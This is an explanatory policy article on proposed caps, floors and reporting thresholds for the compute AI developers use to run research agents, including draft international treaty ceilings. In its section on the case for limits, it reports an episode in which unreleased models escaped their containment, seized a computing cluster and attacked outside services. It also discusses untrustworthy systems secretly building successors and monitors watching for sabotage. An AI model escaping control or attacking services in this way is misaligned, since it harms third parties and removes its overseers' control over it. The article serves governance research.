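# Caps and reporting thresholds on the compute AI developers use to run AI research agents

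## What research inference compute is and why limits on it are proposed

Research inference compute is the computing power that an AI developer spends running its own trained models on its own AI research and development. Most of it goes to agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps, writing code, running it, reading the results and choosing what to do next. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures showing how heavily their researchers had come to rely on agents. Proposals to make developers report or limit this use of computing power appeared the same year. The proposals respond to a worry about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

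### What a developer's chips do

AI developers use their chips for several jobs and can switch most chips between them. Training adjusts a model's internal numerical settings on large amounts of data until its output improves. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A developer uses external inference compute to answer a customer's chatbot question, and research inference compute to run an agent that repairs a training script for an employee. Developers use experiment compute for test training runs and other trials of research ideas, which are usually smaller than the run that produces the final model.

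In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give a hypothetical breakdown of one company's computing time: 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The 64% includes training, experiments, data generation and the inference that serves them, so research inference compute would be only part of it.

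An agent doing research draws on two of these pools, inference and experiment compute. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a change to the training data improves a model. The agent uses inference to read the existing code and write a new script. It then uses experiment compute to train a small model on the changed data, perhaps for several hours. While the job runs, the agent may use almost no inference. When the job ends, the agent uses inference again to read the logs and decide whether to launch another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic trial in which nine agents worked in parallel, proposing ideas and running experiments to test them. The trial took 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. A limit on inference alone would restrict the agents' reading, writing and planning, but not the size of the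 experiments they launch.

### How much developers use agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports figures the company released in September. Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that a person gives the AI system only a broad instruction and oversees the work, while the system does most of the task itself. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operates without a human in the loop.

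Anthropic produced these figures about itself, building its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to rate AI-generated work carries a risk. The number of agents also doesn't reliably indicate compute use, since an agent waiting overnight for a training run uses far less than one working through a large body of code. Anthropic did publish two compute ratios for a sample week in July. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, as did about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. The second ratio implies that the company already has some way of separating the compute behind AI-driven research from the rest, which any reporting rule would require.

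OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human staff's total working time, but by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, though the company notes that its compute supply grew considerably over the same period.

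None of this gives regulators a usable figure. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much compute AI-directed experiments use, what share of research AI has automated, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Without the compute figure, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a given limit would halve current use or leave it unchanged.

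### The argument for a limit

The case for a limit has four premises, and people who accept one often doubt another.

The case for limits begins with the claim that AI agents do research work that would otherwise take a person's time. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent about eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own index of benchmarks, and that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent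 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration below half after accounting for growth in research compute.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote.

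The next premise is that this labour grows with inference compute. A company expands a human research team by hiring from a small pool of people, which takes months. It adds agents by running more copies of a model, which mainly requires chips. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute means both more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. But experiments need chips too. Tadepalli treats labour and compute as joint inputs, since researchers come up with the experiments worth running and need compute to run them. If compute for experiments is the scarcer input, extra agents add little, and a limit on agents slows research only slightly. Fist and Khan, writing for a general audience in August 2026, allow that compute bottlenecks or diminishing returns to research effort could keep capabilities growing only at their current rate even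 as automation spreads.

Advocates argue that faster research could outpace safety work and oversight. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where Fist and Khan work, describes two ways this could happen. Automated research could bring dangerous capabilities forward, leaving less time to develop defences against, for example, an engineered virus. It could also leave fewer humans watching the work. IFP points to an episode in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) raise concerns about unreleased models. They define "internal deployment" as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and warn that a company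 could use an untrustworthy system to work on its successors without outsiders knowing.

IFP itself calls the risks plausible but hard to evaluate on present evidence. OpenAI notes that an automated researcher can also do safety research, which weighs against limits. In Anthropic's sample week, safety work made up twice as large a share of AI-driven research as of research overall. If one company's figures for one week are typical, a limit that ignored what the agents were working on would affect safety work disproportionately.

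The last premise is a practical one, that chips can be counted. Chips are physical objects that sit in data centres and draw a lot of power, and a developer can log the hours each one runs, so they are easier to inspect than ideas or the quality of a research team. It is harder to know what a chip is being used for. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around Astra, then its most capable unreleased model. In the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes) fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so a count of chips would have shown almost no change.

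### How the idea entered policy in 2026

The argument reached policymakers through an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in late July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies, those that build the most capable models, eventually signed it. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter on social media. The letter did not specify a method, and others began proposing details within days. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as controlling when AI systems above a stated level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. IFP proposed that once automated research crossed a carefully chosen threshold, policy should encourage developers to move compute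 and staff from the riskiest work to safety work or serving customers.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves.

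Separately, IFP recommended in August that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

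In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei went further than in his first and asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces Amodei's post, gives the terms. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before letting that model help build later ones, though the model may do safety work in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend it. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that the plan includes no way to restrain the officials who would enforce it, and that rules written around companies with large legal teams would shut out newcomers.

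The most common objection is that if the US slowed down, China would overtake it. Parrack answers that the US has about nine times China's AI compute and can therefore give up some speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, treats limits on compute or on automated research as the most representative form of pacing, and concludes that they would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Both are forecasts about a policy no government has tried.

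### Caps, floors and thresholds

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. Part of the confusion is that "limit" can refer to several instruments. A cap is a maximum. An absolute cap is a fixed quantity of computing power, and a share cap is a percentage of the developer's total compute use or of its fleet, meaning all the chips it owns or rents. An allocation floor is a minimum share that must go to a stated use, such as serving customers or safety research, and the developer can divide the rest as it likes. A threshold is a level at which a duty begins. Above a reporting threshold the developer must disclose what it is doing, above an approval threshold it must get permission, and above a prohibition threshold it must stop, so a prohibition threshold is in practice a cap.

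Amodei's waiting period differs from all of these because it restricts which model may do research and for how long, but not how much compute the research uses. A developer could comply fully and still run as many agents as its chips allow, provided the agents used an older model.

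## What would count towards the limit

A limit on computing power must specify which uses count and over what period. Proposals from 2026 differ on which uses count. The concern behind them is largely about agents, but most would limit a much larger total that includes the agents' own inference.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

The narrow definition covers inference by agents doing AI research. An hour of chip time counts if the chip is running a trained model, the model is working as an agent, and the task is part of the developer's own AI research and development. A test training run doesn't count, even if an agent launched it.

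The broad definition covers all compute used for capabilities research: training, experiments, data generation and the inference used for them. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, including work that also helps safety, whether a person or an agent designed it.

Suppose a developer uses 64,000 of its 100,000 chips for capabilities research, including 10,000 that run research agents. A rule that cuts the compute used to run agents by 20% takes 2,000 chips from them, but the developer can give those chips to experiments, so capabilities research still uses 64,000. A rule that cuts all capabilities research compute by 20% removes 12,800 chips from that research, but the developer could take them all from training and experiments and leave every agent running.

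The choice depends on what the limit is for. A cap on the broad quantity limits the speed of research, but a company could comply and still hand all its remaining research to agents, with few people watching. A cap on agents' inference limits that handover directly, but companies could get around part of it with brute force, for example by using a simple script, with no agent, to train thousands of small models with different settings. Neither cap restricts work on ideas that need little computing power. Lifland and colleagues accept that even if a rule reserved every chip for customers, people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

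*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives a reason to count experiments as well as large training runs. If a rule delayed training but not experiments, researchers would keep finding better algorithms and could apply them all at once when training resumed. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang", and adds that China could steal the unused algorithms in the meantime.

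A wider definition could count all the compute a company puts into internal research and development. The forum essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on this total, with a progressive tax below the cap and a limit on single training runs as a backstop. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which no company could escape by renaming a project. They still prefer to exempt some work, because exemptions leave companies compute for safety research and because public access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

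Westover and Sheffield want a definition that slows AI progress when companies obey it, keeps working when companies reframe their projects, and leads reasonable experts to classify work the same way. They don't think anyone can draw the boundary exactly, so they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds progress. They treat activities that use very little computing power as negligible. If auditors found the definition hard to apply, removing the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development would simplify it.

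### How a company would sort its computing power

Dean and Larsen offer the most detailed scheme for applying a broad definition. A company would log the chip type, hours and time window of every job that runs on its chips, along with other details that depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | User | Content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job; jobs and agents that the job started |
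| External inference | Customer's API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | API key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training; research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | The jobs it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies the account using a model, and tokens are the small units of text a model reads and writes. If the company has promised a customer zero data retention, meaning it keeps no copy of the text, it would not log the transcript.

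The links are the most useful part for a limit on agents. An auditor could start from one agent's session, find the training run that the agent launched, and then find any agents that the run started. From the same log, the auditor could calculate the narrow total, by adding up only the research agents' sessions, or the broad total. The auditor could also calculate a total in between, which would include the agents' inference and the experiments they launched. That total would fit the worry about automated research better than either definition.

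Chips differ in how much work they do in an hour, so the company converts its hours into H100-equivalents. It multiplies the hours on each type of chip by a weight and adds the results. For example, 1,000 hours on a newer chip with a weight of 2.5 count as 2,500 H100-hours. A newer chip may beat the H100 by a wider margin at inference than at training, and a weight based on training speed would then undercount the inference that agents run on it.

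The company then classifies each job as capabilities or non-capabilities work, using both AI classifiers and people. It also estimates idle compute, such as spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Auditors can't ignore it, since a company could hide work there. According to Lifland, auditors must check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no others.

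Dean and Larsen would log all the compute a company uses, including what it rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power that five large developers use, which differs from what they own because some rent most of it from cloud companies. A limit that counted only owned chips would barely restrict the developers that rent.

Developers have begun to publish some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public follow compute allocation, the share of research that AI performs, and how well people oversee agents. Dean and Larsen say they published their scheme quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They also think the exact definition matters little, as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

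### Hard cases

Reinforcement learning uses inference to train a model. The model attempts tasks, and developers call each attempt a rollout. Dean and Larsen classify rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents, so a cap on that whole category would restrict reinforcement learning as well as research agents. A cap on agents alone would have to exclude rollouts, so a developer could set real research problems as training tasks and keep any useful code the model wrote. The broader cap would close this loophole because it would count both rollouts and research agents.

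Synthetic data is material that a model writes for use in training, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The compute used to generate it counts under the broad definition but mostly not under the narrow one, because the model writing the solutions isn't doing research. Only the agent that wrote and supervised the generation script would count under the narrow definition, and its share of the compute may be tiny. The EU's AI Act already counts synthetic data generation towards a model's total computation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. This is only a partial precedent, because the Act assigns computation to a particular model, while a month of general coding by agents may contribute to several models, or to none that the company releases.

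Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A company might run a hacking test to decide whether a model is safe to release, and run the same test on two versions of a model to see which training method works better. The computation is identical, so an auditor would need to know who used the results. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference into capabilities and safety work according to its effects, so comparing training methods counts as capabilities work. The narrow definition excludes most evaluations because the model is the subject of the research. It is unclear whether the definition covers a test that asks a model to improve a training program, because the model then produces research code that the company could use.

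A coding assistant can suggest the next line to a human engineer, or take a broad instruction and work alone for hours. The narrow definition has to draw a boundary somewhere between these. If only unattended sessions counted, a company could avoid the limit by having an employee approve a step every few minutes. Anthropic's researchers told METR they use the models mainly as assistants, so much of today's use might also fall outside the limit. The broad definition depends on what the code is for. Work on training software counts, but work on a billing page could qualify as product development. One engineer may do both in an afternoon with the same API key, so the auditor would have to read transcripts to tell them apart. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn, with some iteration, to judge whether a model's activity assists AI research.

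Counting monitors towards a cap would give developers a reason to run fewer of them, since every chip used to check an agent's actions would be one less for the agent. Exempting them is also difficult, because a model that flags mistakes in an agent's code speeds up research. On a strict reading of Dean and Larsen's test, that positive effect makes the work count. Their log links each monitor to the jobs it monitors, which would help an auditor spot a research agent mislabelled as a monitor, but wouldn't show whether the warnings concerned sabotage or ordinary bugs. Lifland and colleagues would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from a related rule on which models may do AI research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complex or too easy to exploit.

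A developer can also rent agents by paying another AI company for access to a model and setting it to work on the developer's own research code. The supplier logs the computing power as serving a customer, and none of the work runs on the buyer's own chips, so the research counts towards neither company's capabilities total, even under the broad definition. Lifland lists this kind of rental among the things auditors would have to rule out when enforcing a delay on internal use of new models. A regulator could close the gap by requiring buyers to report their purchases or suppliers to report sales to other AI developers.

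Training data can also come from compute that the limit might not cover. An outside firm could generate rollouts or synthetic data and send back the graded results, or a developer could train on its conversations with customers. Lifland and colleagues would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Dean and Larsen would count the portion of external inference that feeds into training. For their hypothetical company, that portion is 2% of all compute, and counting it raises the capabilities figure from 64% to 66%. They also want each company to state explicitly that it isn't using outside compute to get around the disclosure.

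### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Safety researchers often use the same models, code and experiments as their colleagues in capabilities research, and their results can serve both purposes. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as safety work, to make AI systems do what people want. The method also helped turn raw language models into chatbots that customers would pay for.

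To judge such a project in advance, a regulator has to predict where its results will be useful, which the company knows far more about. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capabilities. Counting everything with any benefit to capabilities, as Dean and Larsen propose, would put a good deal of useful safety research under the cap, while exempting everything with a plausible safety purpose would let companies relabel their projects as safety research. In their modelling, Lifland and colleagues assume that every five units of compute set aside for safety improve capabilities as much as one unit spent on capabilities directly. They give no measurements to support this ratio, and it probably varies a lot between projects.

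One proposal would require a company to put a minimum share of its compute into safety research and publish the code and outputs. Auditors would then mainly check that the company had published the work, and would have less need to decide what kind of research it was. Companies would have little reason to use this compute for capabilities research, because they would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all their competitors. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

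Publication makes some of the safety research less useful. A company's most relevant safety experiments may involve the code and algorithms behind its best models. If it had to publish everything, it would probably study older or simpler systems instead, and the findings might not apply to the models that people are worried about. Lifland and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies publish all results and most code, with exceptions agreed in advance for material that would, for example, reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask an auditor for further redactions case by case. The auditor would see the complete records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was still made public. The required share would start low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise once the system seemed to work.

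Publication is also in tension with their case for a slowdown in the US alone, which they defend partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American algorithms to steal. Those companies wouldn't need to steal any capabilities insight published under the rule. The incentive should keep such insights rare, but it can't stop researchers from coming upon some while doing honest safety work.

As an alternative, Lifland and colleagues suggest that auditors confirm the compute is going to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights the research produced. The company could keep its code private, but the auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. Dean and Larsen propose a lighter check, in which each company publishes descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional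 to the compute they use. If each draw is independent, a mislabelled project using 10% of the non-capabilities compute has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once, while one using 1% has about a 26% chance. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from a description.

### Limits on speed and limits on totals

A developer can add up the compute used in a training run once it ends, but agents can keep working for years. Even at a low rate of use, they would eventually reach a lifetime limit, so a lasting limit on inference has to cap either the rate of computation, in FLOP/s, or the total over a stated period.

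Take a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, and suppose the chips perform 40% of the operations they are capable of. Together they perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Over thirty days, or 2.592 million seconds, the total is about 10^26 FLOP. A US export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer in this example uses about that much compute every month without training any model, so none of it would count under a rule that covers only training.

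Individual projects with the same total compute can also run at different speeds. A project that runs 1,000 chips for 100 days performs the same total as one that runs 10,000 chips for 10 days. A ceiling of 5,000 chips would allow the first project and force the second to take at least 20 days. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the total FLOP used to develop each of 36 improvements to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, and the FLOP/s of the hardware used. Each improvement was used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3.

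A speed limit must also state whether it applies to the chips' rated speed or to the operations they actually perform each second. A chip generating text often waits for data from memory, so it may perform far fewer operations than its rated speed allows. Under a rule that permits 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s of actual operations, a developer could use 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s if they ran at 40% of that speed, or 40,000 if they ran at 10%. Dean and Larsen avoid this dependence on how fast the chips run by counting hours of chip time.

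Agents can use computing power in bursts, for instance when a large set of experiments finishes and many agents begin to analyse the results. Suppose a developer's agents use 20,000 chips for 25 days, then 80,000 for five days. Over the 30 days they use 900,000 chip-days, an average of 30,000 chips. Whether the developer complies can depend on whether the limit applies to peak or average use.

| Form of limit | Level | Result |
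|---|---|---|
| Peak | 30,000 chips at any moment | The burst breaks the limit by 50,000 chips |
| Average over 14 days | 30,000 chips | A fortnight containing the burst averages about 41,400 chips, 38% over |
| Average over 30 days | 30,000 chips | The developer just complies |
| Total over 30 days | 900,000 chip-days | The developer just complies |

The 30-day average and the 30-day total are the same rule in different units. At 40% use, both allow about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The peak limit is stricter, but its effect depends on whether the work can wait. If the developer can spread its burst over the quieter days, it runs 30,000 chips all month and does the same amount of computing, with some of the work delayed. If it can't, its total for the month falls by 28%.

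A developer could get around a limit on each calendar month's total by timing its work. It could run agents on all 100,000 chips for the last nine days of one month and the first nine days of the next. Each month's total would stay within the limit of 900,000 chip-days, but the agents would have used 1.8 million in 18 days. A rolling limit, which applies to any 30 consecutive days, prevents this, but it doesn't prevent a company from doing work before the limit takes effect. Lifland and colleagues expect that companies facing a pause might generate training data early and store it.

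A limit on total compute suits the concern about the pace of research, since progress over several months depends more on how much work the agents do than on when they do it. A limit on peak compute suits the concern about supervision, since the peak determines how many agents people must watch at once. A regulator could combine a rolling 30-day total with a higher ceiling on the peak. With a ceiling of 50,000 chips, the developer in the example would have to shrink its five-day burst but could still use its full monthly total by running 26,000 chips instead of 20,000 on the other days.

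## Compute ceilings in draft international agreements

Several draft international agreements would set numerical limits on the computing power anyone may use for AI. They are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The drafts discussed here date from 2023 to 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures on research agents, and most of the ceilings apply to training a model. Two proposals also limit how fast a trained model may run. Those limits could restrict agents, but how much depends on whether they apply to a model, a cluster of chips or a whole company.

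### The numbers in the drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Only four contain thresholds. It distinguishes "strict" thresholds, above which an agreement prohibits an activity, from "regulated" ones, above which the activity needs a licence or monitoring. The comparison is a useful starting point but needs a few corrections and additions.

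Koopmanschap and Barten list ceilings of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for speed in the column headed "Miotti". These figures come from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and co-authors. Miotti's earlier complete draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), set the training ceiling a thousand times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, and did not limit speed.

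The comparison also describes the regulated tier in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as licensing, but for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, Aguirre asks only that companies register the run in a government database. However, in his example, the operator of a cluster of fast-connected chips that can perform 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", an authority that receives data on what the chips are doing and decides on requests for more computation.

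*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the longest draft, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Koopmanschap and Barten list no monitoring level in it for post-training, the further training that a model receives after its main run. But the draft defines a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its 10^22 FLOP monitoring level applies to post-training too.

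| Draft | Training ceiling | Ceiling on the speed of running models | Lower tier | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | None | Safeguards above 10^21 FLOP | An AI system |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | Licence above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | Not specified in the comparison |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Registration above 10^25 FLOP; remote permission for clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s | A model for the ceilings, a cluster for the permission |
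| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed | Not specified in the comparison |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | None | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP; declared sites for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | A training run, or a cluster for the site rule |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and for Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* are the ones Koopmanschap and Barten report.

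The same number in the table can mean different limits because the drafts count FLOP differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count both the 16-bit equivalent and the total operations in whatever format the developer used, then take the higher figure. Developers now do much of their computing in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and Miotti's definition doesn't include a method for converting those into 32-bit operations. Two governments could therefore sign a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and disagree about whether a given run had crossed it.

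### What a ceiling on training leaves out

A ceiling on training compute usually doesn't count the compute used to run agents on a finished model. If the developer from the previous section used all 100,000 of its chips to run agents, the chips would perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours. That equals the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow, but none of it would count towards their limit.

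Miotti's draft treaty goes further than the others by banning use as well. Article II prohibits developing, deploying, possessing and using systems above the ceiling, although the treaty's summary mentions only development. According to Scher and colleagues, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The models that now do research at Anthropic and OpenAI are almost certainly among the larger ones trained since, so under the treaty companies would have to switch those agents off.

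Under Miotti's treaty, a company could still switch its research agents to a smaller model, and the treaty wouldn't limit how many it ran. If the smaller model had taken more than 10^21 FLOP to train, the company would have to show that it was following safety rules, such as outside audits and information security requirements, but it could still give the agents every chip it had. Miotti's ceiling restricts which models may do research, and in that respect it resembles Amodei's waiting period more than a cap on research inference compute.

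### Ceilings on speed

The ceilings in FLOP/s could limit agents directly. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the figure Scher and colleagues use in their conversions. Dividing each ceiling by that speed gives the number of H100s it would allow.

| Threshold | H100s, counting rated speed | H100s, counting operations performed at 40% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | about 250 |
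| 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | about 2,500 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | about 10,000 | about 25,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | about 100,000 | about 250,000 |

Aguirre gives some support to both ways of counting. He defines the inference rate as the compute used to produce a model's next output, divided by the time between outputs, which would count only the operations that chips perform. He also suggests that for a model running steadily, the speed of the whole cluster is a good approximation. If regulators took that to mean the rated speed, the ceiling would allow less than half as many chips as counting operations performed.

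A model running at the inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^27 operations, Aguirre's entire training allowance, in 116 days. He set the caps high because they target runaway superintelligence. He expects compute limits are unlikely to prevent human-level AI unless they are "quite low", and he relies on liability and safety rules for less extreme systems. Under his liability scheme, a developer could avoid the strictest liability by keeping its models below a compute threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. For inference, that threshold would be at most 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s at rated speed.

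The ceiling's scope also matters. Aguirre's table of risk tiers applies it to "any model". Elsewhere he describes a limit on the inference that an "AI system" can perform, which may include several connected neural networks and other software. His approximation uses the speed of a cluster. None of these passages applies the ceiling to everything a company runs.

Suppose a company runs a single model on 300,000 H100s, spread evenly over four data centres. Half the chips serve customers and half run research agents, which work in separate teams using at most 5,000 chips each. A ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s, measured by rated speed, could have very different effects depending on which chips are counted together.

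| Unit the ceiling applies to | Largest quantity counted | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the company runs | 300,000 chips | It must stop running models on about two-thirds of the chips |
| One model, counting all its copies | 300,000 chips | The same cut, unless it divides the work among several models |
| One cluster | 75,000 chips | None |
| One system of connected agents | 5,000 chips, if each team is the largest system | None |

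Even the strictest version would let the company decide where most of the cut fell. It could stop serving customers and keep about 100,000 chips running research agents, which would then lose only a third of their chips. To prevent this, the ceiling would have to apply specifically to inference used for research, or the company would have to reserve a minimum amount of compute for customers.

*A Narrow Path* sets a ceiling ten times lower, at about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say whether it applies to a model, a cluster or a developer. If it applies to each cluster, a company could break up its clusters and face little or no cut, while on another reading the same company could face a cut of more than 95%. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own because it would put all frontier AI development under a single international body. If one body ran all the research,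 a limit per developer would be nearly the same as a limit for the whole world.

### How Aguirre's definitions reach automated research

Aguirre's method of counting compute would include some research inference in the training total. Most measures of training compute add up the operations in the training run. Aguirre starts from the finished model and counts every earlier computation whose result could have changed it, including data preparation. If another model produced some of the data, he also counts the computation behind that output, and so on backwards. The count stops wherever a person made a significant change to the inputs.

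Taken literally, this includes the work of research agents. If an agent wrote the training code for a new model, the inference used to write it counts toward the new model's total, because a different answer from the agent could have led to a different model. Agents on 30,000 H100s, running at 40% of rated speed, would perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations in a year. If all of that work fed into one model without significant human input, it would use up more than a third of the 10^27 FLOP ceiling before training began.

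Compute used for experiments could also count towards a model's total. Aguirre gives the example of a developer that trains several models and discards most of them on the basis of human judgement. The discarded trials don't count towards the model it keeps. By the same logic, they should count if an agent made the choice, since a different result in any trial could have changed it. A model chosen from fifty trials of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 5 × 10^26 FLOP if an agent chose it, but only 10^25 FLOP if a person did.

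This counts more compute against automated research than against research that people direct. It fits the worry about recursive self-improvement better than any other ceiling in these drafts, although Aguirre presents the definitions as a general accounting method. It would also be easy to exploit. A company could have an employee rewrite an agent's instructions or choose between its results, then claim that the count should restart. Aguirre doesn't define a "significant" human change, so an auditor would have to judge each case from records of who decided what.

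Enforcing the limit on speed might be simpler. Aguirre proposes building controls into the chips so that a governor could license a fixed amount of inference at a time and require new permission when it ran out. Another control would cap the size of a cluster by restricting which chips can connect to one another. These controls could enforce a limit on research inference if a company kept its research chips separate, but the hardware couldn't distinguish an agent improving a training algorithm from one answering a customer.

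### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A technical body would set the detailed rules, and either government could veto its decisions. The draft limits the amount of compute used for training and restricts research on certain subjects, but it sets no numerical ceiling on inference by existing models.

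Under the agreement, developers could carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit their training code and data for review, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would check that the run used only methods from an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be prohibited, though the technical body might grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

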